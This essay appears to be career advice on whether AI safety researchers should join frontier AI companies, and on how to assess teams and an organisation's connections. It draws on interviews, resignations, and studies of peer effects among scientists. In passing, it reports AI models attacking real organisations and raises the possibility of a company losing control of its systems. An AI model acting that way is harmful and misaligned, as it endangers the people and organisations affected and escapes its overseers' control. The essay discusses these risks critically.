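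Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, defended the company that July in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways nobody else can. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on rivals to do the same. It also has the most powerful models, so it can tell the rest of the world how they behave. He compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs that his former employer funded. Campaigners persuaded many food companies to pledge an affordable change, and Karnofsky estimates that companies have kept perhaps half or more of those pledges. Laws would have achieved more, but they were far harder to get.

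The usual objection is that such a company speeds up a dangerous race. Karnofsky replies that people misunderstand the race. He thinks several leading companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, whereas people imagine that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only for fear of the others. If that were so, he agrees, joining would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong. But he thinks that if Anthropic stopped, the companies that aren't worried would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and that the result would be worse overall.

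Karnofsky admits that his marriage to Anthropic's president keeps him from being neutral. He adds that it makes his case unusual, because a nonprofit's main advantage is its independence and nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

The best reply to him is that shutting down would send a signal. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up its business over the risk of extinction, and that rivals would see that coordination might be possible. It concedes that a shutdown would probably not lead directly to good regulation or a joint slowdown. No frontier company has tried this, so both sides are guessing about its effects.

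There is better evidence on what rivals want, and it has shifted since Karnofsky spoke. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. By late November OpenAI had published a measure of improvement in its early-stage training, and Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the company proposed using it to pace development. If these leaders mean what they say, the race is more of a coordination problem than Karnofsky thought, which makes pressing for an agreement more valuable. However, the companies fear that such an agreement would break antitrust law, Chinese competitors have not joined in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released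 new flagship models in the autumn.

Jacob Coxon rejects the argument that a responsible company should join the race to build frontier AI. He spent three years researching how to train new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect no rival to be as responsible. In his statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he argues that accepting the race is an arrogant gamble and should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. He is optimistic about coordination, and thinks that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have made agreements between American companies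 more workable.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force teams to cut corners. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested but still held OpenAI shares, presumably the ones he later pledged to donate. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on his interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He now thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. His objection applies to every frontier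 company, so a candidate can't answer it by choosing the most careful one.

The record on spreading good practices is mixed. Rivals wrote safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023, but by 2026 the leading companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Lobbying matters too, since Karnofsky himself thinks getting the risk really low will take government policy. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. On his reading of the leaked text, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one federal court and proved an imminent risk, and the order would lapse after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. A draft is an opening position in a negotiation,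 and other powers such as export controls would remain, but the text is worth reading for a candidate who counts on Anthropic's lobbying to justify its place in the race.

Carlsmith judges Anthropic by imagining the present world with and without it, and feels worse about the world without it. He notes that this comparison can mislead, because without the company its staff would be doing something else, possibly something more useful. He concludes that Anthropic is probably a good thing, but is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at a major funder of AI safety, mostly studying risks from AI, and still couldn't settle whether the company does more good than harm, so most candidates won't settle it in the week they have to answer an offer.

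### A good job in a harmful company

Carlsmith's more important argument, in his November 2025 essay, is that Anthropic's overall effect is "not a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work there would do good. He knows people concerned with safety who work at institutions he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there. He still starts from the pessimistic assumption that a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, which is a × C in the formula. The employee's own work has to outweigh this, and people tend to judge their own work generously.

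His reasoning about his own job shows how to do this. Anthropic hired him to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He partly accepts the objection that such a document hardly matters because the main danger comes from models that disobey their instructions. But he sees reasons to do the work that don't depend on Anthropic being a good company. He thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions, that the wording may affect how easily researchers can get a model to comply, and that it matters for preventing misuse by people seeking power. He also expected to learn a great deal from the job, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance.

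One commenter said the essay reads like a full justification for refusing the job. That reading is understandable, because Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and says no developer has an adequate plan. The commenter thought he had missed the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss and support efforts to restrain AI development. He replies that a pause is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe, and that a company can itself support restraint by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation. His argument is weaker when he compares the job with his own best alternative. He says this comparison causes a lot of his uncertainty, but he won't explain his thinking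 about it, so readers can't check it.

Carlsmith also leaves open whether it is wrong to join a project that endangers everyone, even if taking the job has good consequences. He has a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows are right to join, but he doesn't try to prove it. A candidate with the opposite intuition has sufficient reason to decline, whatever the estimate of s.

### Which jobs count as safety roles

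80,000 Hours divides jobs at frontier AI companies by their main effect. It favours research on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and threats, as well as information security, designing the rules for releasing models, and some governance work. It thinks the vast majority of jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress. These include sales, marketing, fundraising, recruitment, most operations, and engineering to make models more powerful. It advises against these jobs unless the candidate trusts the company's leadership.

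Some jobs fall between the groups. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job supporting a safety team often helps, although operations in general does not. It thinks governance staff often do useful work but warns that they write rules for their own employer. For example, someone on a policy team could spend months on a text like Anthropic's draft bill under a job title that sounds like a safety role. The candidate should ask what the last person in the job produced and who used it.

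The reasoning in the 80,000 Hours review has aged better than its facts, most of which date from August 2024. The review named Meta as the only leading company without policies for catastrophic risk, but Meta has since published a safety framework. Its concerns about OpenAI centre on the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and the departures of 2024. A candidate today should give more weight to OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

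The distinction between pretraining a model and working on it afterwards has also weakened. 80,000 Hours thought that scaling up pretraining sped up AI progress most and that later work mattered less. Since late 2024, however, companies have gained much of their models' skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so an engineer can no longer assume that a job in this later stage is mostly harmless.

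One can reasonably argue for taking a capabilities job anyway, to learn the trade and move into safety later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would therefore increase the field by a six-thousandth, while a future leader in safety might matter far more. But in the invented example above, a six-thousandth of 20,000 units of harm is still more than 3 units, and researchers at frontier companies presumably affect progress more than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything, and recommends looking hard for another place to learn.

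Other people go further and claim that worried researchers do more good in capabilities teams than in safety teams, because they see more of what the company is building and colleagues can't as easily dismiss their concerns as a safety specialist's habit. Coxon is an example. He trained models for a living and his warning reached a huge audience, but he spent three years making models more capable before he gave it.

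### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Even a real safety role may cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The technique helps control models and is widely considered part of alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the entire field.

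The strictest critics, who advise engineers never to join a frontier company, expect these companies to keep using any safety result that improves their products, whatever the researcher intended. Research into how a network works may reveal ways to make it more efficient, and a test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score they can try to raise. Safety work may also reassure customers and governments enough for the company to keep scaling. These critics conclude that one more researcher won't solve the hard problems before the company builds something it can't control.

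Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, makes a different complaint in an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies. He thinks their safety work does too little to slow the race because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If both complaints are right, safety work that helps the product speeds up the race, and the company may ignore safety work that hinders it.

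Some work avoids both problems. Protecting a model from theft doesn't make it more capable, and a company has its own reasons to do it. Karnofsky thinks there are many measures like this, which reduce risk a lot and put little burden on a company. One of his examples is filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving harmful answers. These may make the model more acceptable to customers, but they do little to make the next one smarter.

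80,000 Hours adds that faster progress isn't always worse. If research slows while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities, leaving society less time to adapt to intermediate systems. This is possible, but it is a convenient argument for people who are already speeding things up. 80,000 Hours also notes that OpenAI used it while Altman was pursuing large ventures to expand computing power, which would make such a jump bigger.

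No study cited on either side measures how much a safety technique has sped up AI or reduced the risk from it. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that this is controversial. A candidate can get better evidence about a particular team by asking what its last five projects were and who used each result. If product teams used four of the results, s is probably small. In the invented example, cutting s from 5 units to 1 turns the researcher's 3 units of good into 1 unit of harm. If outside researchers used several of the results, or one of them led the company to restrict a model, the team is doing safety work.

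### What insiders have changed

Many people join in the hope of influencing the company's decisions. Sceptics reply that the most reckless company sets the pace, that commercial pressure wears down people who resist it, and that most of the safety-minded people who tried this at OpenAI eventually left. The events of 2026 are better evidence than either side had before, and they support the case for influence from inside more than most sceptics expected.

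*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers with unusual power over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI research. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns.

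Wiblin calls what employees and other critics have achieved "pretty remarkable" given how modest their effort has been. He thinks their pressure works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. Top researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives a company a strong reason to respond when one of them threatens to leave.

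Factors other than staff pressure could also explain these changes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Other sources said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to the safety incidents. The training pauses came after models had attacked real organisations, which would give any company reason to stop and investigate. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats this as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent, although the stated reason was a breach of trust, not their opinions.

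A new employee should expect much less influence than the people in these stories. Most of them are either established researchers whom a company would struggle to replace or members of a group of more than a thousand. 80,000 Hours says that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, only a bonus for people whose work is useful anyway. It also thinks criticism counts for more from someone who does the job very well.

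Whistleblowing has further difficulties. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a recent hire may never learn of the danger. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because afterwards the company is likely to keep them away from important work even if the law prevents it from firing them. There may also be no single moment that outsiders would recognise as an emergency, and the person may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late.

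A resignation is easier, and Coxon's had a visible effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew when the company heads called for a slowdown, some within a week of his statement. The Irish Times reports that employees at several companies had already met after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was being built too fast. Coxon may therefore have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Few people could repeat his success, since many researchers had quit with similar warnings before him to much less effect, and the chance to resign influentially is a poor reason to take a job.

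### Beliefs that change after joining

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that working at a frontier company can change an employee's mind for reasons the employee wouldn't endorse. Bengio describes a similar experience, in which he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and told himself that somebody else would fix any serious problem in time. But he was mostly a university professor then, and the motive he describes was attachment to his research, which a person can have at any employer.

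Some long-serving safety staff at Anthropic are still worried about catastrophe, which is evidence against the theory that people who join an AI company stop believing in the risk. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. However, these are public statements from only two people, and both may have been worried before they joined.

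In a TIME interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a different change, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on doing their own part as safely as they can. They still believe the risk is serious, but that belief no longer affects their choices. This is harder to detect than complacency because they still sound worried and can give a high estimate of the risk when asked. A candidate should find out what worried employees have done about their worries in the past year.

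As precautions, Carlsmith published many of his views before he joined Anthropic, planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with the company, and arranged his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value. He refused to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', which is reasonable, since people inside a company also learn things that ought to change their minds. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and thinks people less sensitive than average to social pressure are better suited to these jobs.

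Candidates can make it easier to tell later why their views changed by writing a page before their first day on how dangerous they think AI is, what they think the company is doing wrong and what would show that they were mistaken. A trusted friend outside the company keeps a copy, and a year later the two can discuss what evidence caused each change. The employee has probably learned something if they can name a result or an event, but has probably drifted if their only explanation is that everyone at work sees it differently.

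### What people can do from outside

Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team under Hubinger and left at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he wants companies to limit how fast capabilities improve. He thinks engineers can build the technical machinery for this, but he doubts that politicians will act while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems, or let them improve themselves rapidly, without the public ever knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, and wants companies to report more incidents and near-misses and to submit to outside assessment.

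People often cite the secrecy of frontier companies as a reason to work inside one, where the information is. Benton sees the same secrecy as a reason to work outside, because if outsiders can't see enough, somebody has to build the means for them to see more, and employees can't provide an independent check on their own employer. Which argument applies depends on the work. Someone needs to be inside to shape how Claude behaves or protect a model from theft, but outside to tell the public whether a company's safety claims are true, even though outsiders have worse access.

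The objection to Benton's plan is that evaluators still depend on companies for access, and often for permission to publish. The situation has improved a little with OpenAI's embedded evaluators and its published measure of training progress, and Benton is betting that the improvement will continue. A candidate who thinks companies will stop cooperating as soon as an assessment threatens a major release should value the job at METR less, unless new laws are likely to force companies to cooperate.

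In a letter published on 8 October 2026, Bengio asks people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether. He rejects the argument that a careful company must build powerful AI before a careless one does, or America before China, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. But he concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" to do good. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that LawZero and groups like it need more people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, a large sum for a nonprofit but only about a fortieth of what Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised. The nonprofit also intends to build powerful AI, so the same three questions apply to it.

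80,000 Hours suggests learning machine-learning skills at companies that apply AI without pushing the frontier. It notes that government bodies can't match AI companies' pay and have more trouble recruiting. A capable person may therefore contribute more in government than the salary or prestige would suggest. Carlsmith shares a related worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, but thinks his role there suits him better than any he could have elsewhere.

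### Answers that would change the decision

Hubinger and Benton worked on the same team and both think AI might kill everyone, yet one stayed and the other left. Someone's estimate of the danger therefore can't settle this choice alone. Candidates who spend weeks refining theirs are mostly working on the wrong question, because the kind of job matters more.

Whether to take a job that mainly builds or sells more capable models depends almost entirely on whether the company makes the world safer. The candidate should decline unless they are confident that it does, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't justify much confidence about any of these companies. Wanting to influence the company's decisions isn't a good enough reason to take such a job unless the role comes with real power over those decisions from the start. Someone who wants the job purely for training should first check whether they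 could learn the same skills at an evaluator, a university or an ordinary software company.

The case for joining a frontier AI company to do safety research is strongest when the work needs unreleased models or a role in internal decisions, when people outside the company use the results, and when the candidate can explain what the work would achieve even if the company's leaders are no better than their rivals. It fails if the team's results go mainly into products, or if an outside employer offers similar work with good enough access. The case for information security work depends least on these questions, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model is useful whoever built it.

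A candidate who still can't decide should compare how bad each mistake would be. Someone who wrongly stays outside loses some access and a good deal of pay, but can usually apply again. The mistake of joining may mean spending years speeding up something they fear, while their income and friendships give them reasons not to notice. If the inside job looks only slightly better, the outside one is the safer choice.

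## Team quality: judging the people you would work with

Once a candidate has ruled out harmful jobs, the choice is often between teams. Colleagues affect which projects a new hire gets, how soon somebody spots their mistakes and what they can do two years later. A candidate can judge a team by checking seven specific things: the direct manager, the skill of close colleagues, research judgement, feedback and mentoring, management competence, staff turnover and months of funding left.

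The direct manager matters most because this person assigns the work and defends it to the rest of the organisation. Someone can write excellent papers and still manage badly, for example by changing the team's priorities every fortnight or avoiding telling people that their work is poor.

You can judge colleagues' skill from their code, papers and reports, but a skilled team can still lack research judgement, the ability to pick questions worth answering and drop the rest. Ngo warns in *AGI safety career advice* that most projects and most research directions fail, and that complicated mathematics or algorithms can hide the lack of any good reason to expect success. It is a bad sign if the team can't explain in plain words why its approach should work.

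A candidate can estimate how much time a manager would have to mentor them. A manager who spends 20 hours a week on 4 people has 5 hours for each, including time to read their drafts. With 12 people, the manager has 1 hour 40 minutes for each.

Turnover in a small team is easy to misread. If each member of a team of six has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the team has about a 22% chance of losing two or more by chance alone. Two departures in a year are therefore a reason to ask questions but not to turn down the job, though four would be hard to put down to chance.

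The number of months an organization can keep operating is its money in the bank plus signed grants, divided by its monthly spending. A nonprofit with $3.6 million that spends $250,000 a month has just over 14 months left. If it is about to hire four people at $15,000 a month each, it has under 12. A team at a frontier company is less likely to run out of money, but the company can dissolve it, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

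### The team and the organisation's name

Most of these things vary between teams at the same employer as well as between employers. Suppose one employer's teams average 7 out of 10 for quality and another's average 6, with a standard deviation of 2 points at both. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random team from the weaker employer will be better than a random team from the stronger one about 36% of the time. An employer's name is useful evidence when a candidate knows nothing else, but a few good conversations with the team can outweigh it.

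The organisation's reputation still matters because the team may change. A manager may resign a month after the new hire arrives, and a strong organisation is more likely to have a good replacement. The candidate should ask who would take over and try to meet that person too.

### How to check before accepting

A candidate can start with the team's three most recent outputs, since the best three will make any team look good, and ask what changed because of each one. Perhaps another group used the method, a company fixed a fault, or the team itself abandoned an idea. Negative results count if somebody acted on them. For policy teams, a candidate can also check whether each report proposed something specific, since Ngo thinks people in AI governance overrate analysis and underrate proposals. One output without any effect means little, particularly if it is recent, but three in a row should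 worry a candidate.

Candidates can next ask the manager about a project he or she stopped. Since most research fails, a manager with several years' experience should have an example. The useful details are what evidence led the manager to stop the project, how long the manager took to act on it, and what happened to the person doing the work. If that person suffered for it, others will probably hide their failures.

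A candidate can then speak to a former member, preferably one the manager didn't suggest. Comparing the author list of a two-year-old paper with the current team page usually produces a few names. Former and current members are both biased samples, so it helps to ask both about the same events.

A work trial is worth doing if the employer offers one, because it shows the candidate how the team treats work in progress. The candidate can note how long feedback takes, whether it is specific enough to act on, and whether anyone changes their mind when the candidate makes a good argument. Managers may give a trial more attention than their staff's work, so it helps to ask a junior employee how long they usually wait for comments.

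The answers in this table are invented, but they show what to listen for.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| To the manager: "Which project did you last stop, and why?" | "A lie detector for models. It only worked on examples we had written ourselves, so I ended it after four months." | "We've been lucky. Everything we start tends to work out." |
| To the manager: "How did the last junior person you managed improve?" | "She used to change three things at once in each experiment. We planned five together, and now she plans her own." | "He was brilliant already, so I left him to it." |
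| To the manager: "How long could the team continue without new money?" | "Fourteen months, or eleven if we fill all four vacancies." | "Funding has never been a problem for us." |
| To a colleague: "What happened to the last draft you showed your manager?" | "I had it back in two days. She said the main graph didn't support my claim, and she was right." | "He's incredibly busy, but he's very supportive." |
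| To a colleague: "When did the team last disagree about what to work on?" | "In May. Two of us wanted to drop a benchmark. We lost, but the reasons are in the notes." | "We all see things the same way here." |
| To a former member: "Would you work for this manager again?" | "Yes, though I'd ask for fewer projects at once." | "It's a fantastic organisation." |

The good answers contain details that someone else could confirm, and several include something unflattering. The former member's bad answer is polite but avoids the question. One bad answer shouldn't rule out a team, since a new team may not have had time to stop anything.

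### Do strong colleagues make people better?

Career advice tends to assume that good colleagues improve a researcher's work. This is hard to prove, because good researchers gather in the same places and would probably have done well anywhere. Economists have therefore looked for events that removed a scientist's colleagues for reasons unrelated to that scientist's own work.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It counted the papers of their 5,267 coauthors on staff at American medical schools, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals. It compared most of these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died.

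In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that coauthors' output fell by 8.8% after a star scientist died, or 8.2% with the comparison group. Output still fell by about 5% when papers written with the star were left out. The loss became clear after three or four years, and output did not recover. Most of the pairs had no active project together when the star died, since their last joint paper was nine years old on average. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas as well as help with the work.

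Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most. The paper gives 12.2% for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap, but this looks like their extra loss compared with the other coauthors. The coefficients in the paper's table imply a total fall of about 17% for this group and 6.5% for the others. Coauthors at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere.

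*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) examines the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Within two years, the government had removed between 13% and 18% of the scientists in physics, chemistry and mathematics, many of them outstanding. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Waldinger compared the scientists who remained in both kinds of department from 1925 to 1938, and found no evidence that the quality or number of local colleagues affected their output.

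*大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a review in Japanese, reproduces the main estimates of how colleagues affect a researcher's output. When the average output of a physicist's departmental colleagues rose by one paper a year, the physicist's own output fell by an estimated 0.054 papers a year, with a standard error of 0.035. The 95% range runs from a loss of about 0.12 papers to a gain of about 0.015, so a useful benefit is unlikely. The estimates for chemists and mathematicians were also close to zero.

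### Why the two results differ

The studies differ mainly in who counts as a colleague. Azoulay et al. looked at coauthors, whereas Waldinger looked at everyone in a department, including people who may hardly have spoken to each other. 小野塚 suggests that the strength of a working tie matters more than distance.

An earlier version of Waldinger's paper (Waldinger 2009) supports this. It also covers scientists who lost a coauthor in the dismissals, and most of these collaborations were between departments. Losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had collaborated in the previous four years or so. This is also consistent with Azoulay and colleagues' finding that coauthors at the star's own institution suffered no extra loss, although they caution that the institution may have compensated those coauthors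 in other ways.

Waldinger's physicists seemed to recover after a few years, while the American life scientists did not. His data also stop in 1938, so they could miss a benefit that takes a decade to appear. And expelling a large part of a profession may change much more about research than one death does, although Waldinger checked for effects on funding and promotion.

A small AI safety team has features of both settings. Waldinger also tested narrower groups, such as the theoretical physicists in one department. These groups averaged 3.5 people, about the size of a small safety team, and he still found no benefit. But each of those scientists could pursue his own research. Four people who share code, argue over the same experiment and write one report are much more like coauthors, so the coauthor results are a better guide for them. The departmental result is a better guide if the four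 work on separate projects and meet once a week.

Both studies are only indirect evidence for a candidate, because they measure what established scientists lose when a colleague disappears, which may differ from what a newcomer gains by joining a team. They also count papers, but an evaluator's best work in a year might be one private report that delays a dangerous release. The losses, 5 to 17%, are also modest. For an experienced researcher, better colleagues are worth having, but they don't justify choosing a much less useful project.

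### When the team should count most

The evidence is much stronger for beginners. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the same dismissals to study doctoral students in mathematics. When the quality of a department's professors rose by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor rose by 10. The student's lifetime citations also rose by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. In the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger writes that local colleagues matter to young researchers who don't yet have a professional network elsewhere, while professors depend on their coauthors.

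In the American study, Azoulay and colleagues similarly found that the loss was smaller for older coauthors, and they could not detect it in those more than 25 years past their degree.

Beginners probably gain more because much research skill is tacit, learned by working beside someone who already has it. People can learn how to train a model from a textbook, but a textbook helps less with choosing which of ten experiments to run first or noticing that a result is too good to be true. For someone in a first or second research job, the manager and the feedback should therefore usually matter more than the other parts of team quality, and can justify a lower salary or a less famous employer. Ngo adds that research with quick feedback is the safest choice for people who have to learn without a mentor.

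Someone with ten years' experience can give the team less weight, because they bring their own contacts and may be the person others learn from. They should still check the manager and the funding, since a bad manager can waste anyone's time. People who change fields fall in between. An experienced security engineer may need no help with security but a lot of help judging which threats from AI are realistic.

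### Famous teams and unimportant work

An employer's prestige is quick to look up and gives some evidence of the quality of its team. Waldinger measured the quality of professors by their citations, which are close to a measure of reputation, and found that it predicted how well their students would do. But those professors taught the students themselves, whereas a famous company's reputation may rest on researchers whom a new hire will never meet, or who have left.

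A team may also succeed because of whom it attracts. Creanza's *‘Returning Brains’* studied Italian academics between 2000 and 2020, after a tax break drew researchers from abroad. Productive recruits raised the average output of their groups. About half of the rise was the recruits' own work, and most of the rest came from other productive researchers joining the group, not from existing members improving. A candidate who sees that everyone on a team is excellent should therefore ask what the least experienced member could do on arrival and what they can do now.

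80,000 Hours points out that working with a high-performing team gives people an impressive credential, in addition to what they learn. The credential can justify choosing the better-known of two similar teams, but it is a poor reason to accept a manager who has no time to teach.

Excellent people can also work hard on something that doesn't matter. Ngo lists several research agendas that he thinks newcomers overrate, including one that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, defends in a book. Ngo may be wrong about any of them, but they can't all be worth the time of the field's best people. Suppose strong colleagues raise a researcher's output by 10%, but the team's agenda is half as likely to matter as another team's. The researcher can then expect to contribute 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as much as on the other team.

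A leader's fame can make such a mistake harder to correct. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published markedly more. One possible reason is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. A candidate joining a team built around one well-known researcher should ask both the researcher and a junior member what result would make the researcher abandon the agenda. A team in which neither can name one is unlikely to notice if its agenda is wrong.

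A beginner can reasonably spend a year or two on a doubtful research agenda, provided it does no harm and the mentor is very good, because the skills will transfer to better questions. Before starting, they should set a date to reconsider, since their views may drift once they join.

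## Centrality: how connected the organisation is, and when distance is better

A skilled team can do excellent work that never reaches anyone who could use it. Whether the work reaches those people depends partly on the organisation's centrality, or how well connected it is.

Suppose a researcher is investigating whether a common safety test misses one kind of deception. At a well-connected organisation, she may hear months before she has a result that another group is studying the same problem, and avoid repeating its work. People in that group may become her coauthors or recommend her for her next job. If she finds that the test does miss this deception, a colleague may know the person at a developer who runs the test and can change it. In an isolated university department, she might publish the same result and wait for the right person to read it.

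The value of these advantages depends on the work and the person. Early information matters most in research on current models, because a new model can make a finding out of date within months. Contacts help newcomers most, since they have few. A short path to users matters a great deal for a test but hardly at all for a theory that nobody will apply for ten years.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind may work close to the people who build Gemini and still be slow to reach anyone outside. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones.

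### Fame and connections

Press coverage and large followings mostly measure fame, and an organisation can be famous without being connected to anyone who makes decisions. The AI Safety Index is well known, but most companies' grades have stayed the same or fallen. A government tester that reports privately may be almost unknown to the public and still have the attention of the one person who can delay a release.

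The best public sign that an employer is well connected is that other organisations use its methods, because adopting someone else's method takes effort. Invitations to test a model or advise a government are also evidence, especially if they are repeated, since a first invitation may have been for show. A candidate can look up where the last five or six people who left now work. If they went to several kinds of employer, a new hire will probably have an introduction to each. Shared addresses and joint papers show whom the staff meet, but not whether anyone acts on what they hear.

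METR, the independent evaluator, does well on some of these measures because it has working links with developers and other researchers. OpenAI has given it access to models and let it publish its own report on them, though OpenAI could end that relationship whenever it wants. Joe Benton came to METR from Anthropic's safety team in 2026, and some alumni of the Astra fellowship work there too. These links don't show that lawmakers listen to METR. A candidate who wants to affect regulation could ask which official last requested METR's help and what that official did with it.

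AISI, the British government's institute, has almost the opposite profile. Its staff have ready access to ministers, but the companies that build most frontier models are American and can ignore British advice. By its own account, AISI played a central role at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but those were in 2023 and 2024, before its mandate changed. Its links with researchers are more recent. AISI groups were among the hosts for the MATS fellowship in summer 2026, and Geoffrey Irving is leaving AISI to start a nonprofit, which will give his former colleagues a contact there. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and a candidate can check which companies and evaluators mention it in their reports.

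Any of these measures can go out of date quickly. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, which looked at hiring for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Hiring isn't the same as influence, but someone who joined DeepMind in 2022 to be at the centre of European AI research would have seen that centre begin to shift within three years.

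### Why links between groups can be worth more

Some connections are worth much more than others, which a simple count ignores. If ten contacts work in the same building and read the same drafts, the tenth rarely knows anything the other nine haven't mentioned. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) explain in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* that new information is usually thought to be valuable because few people nearby have it.

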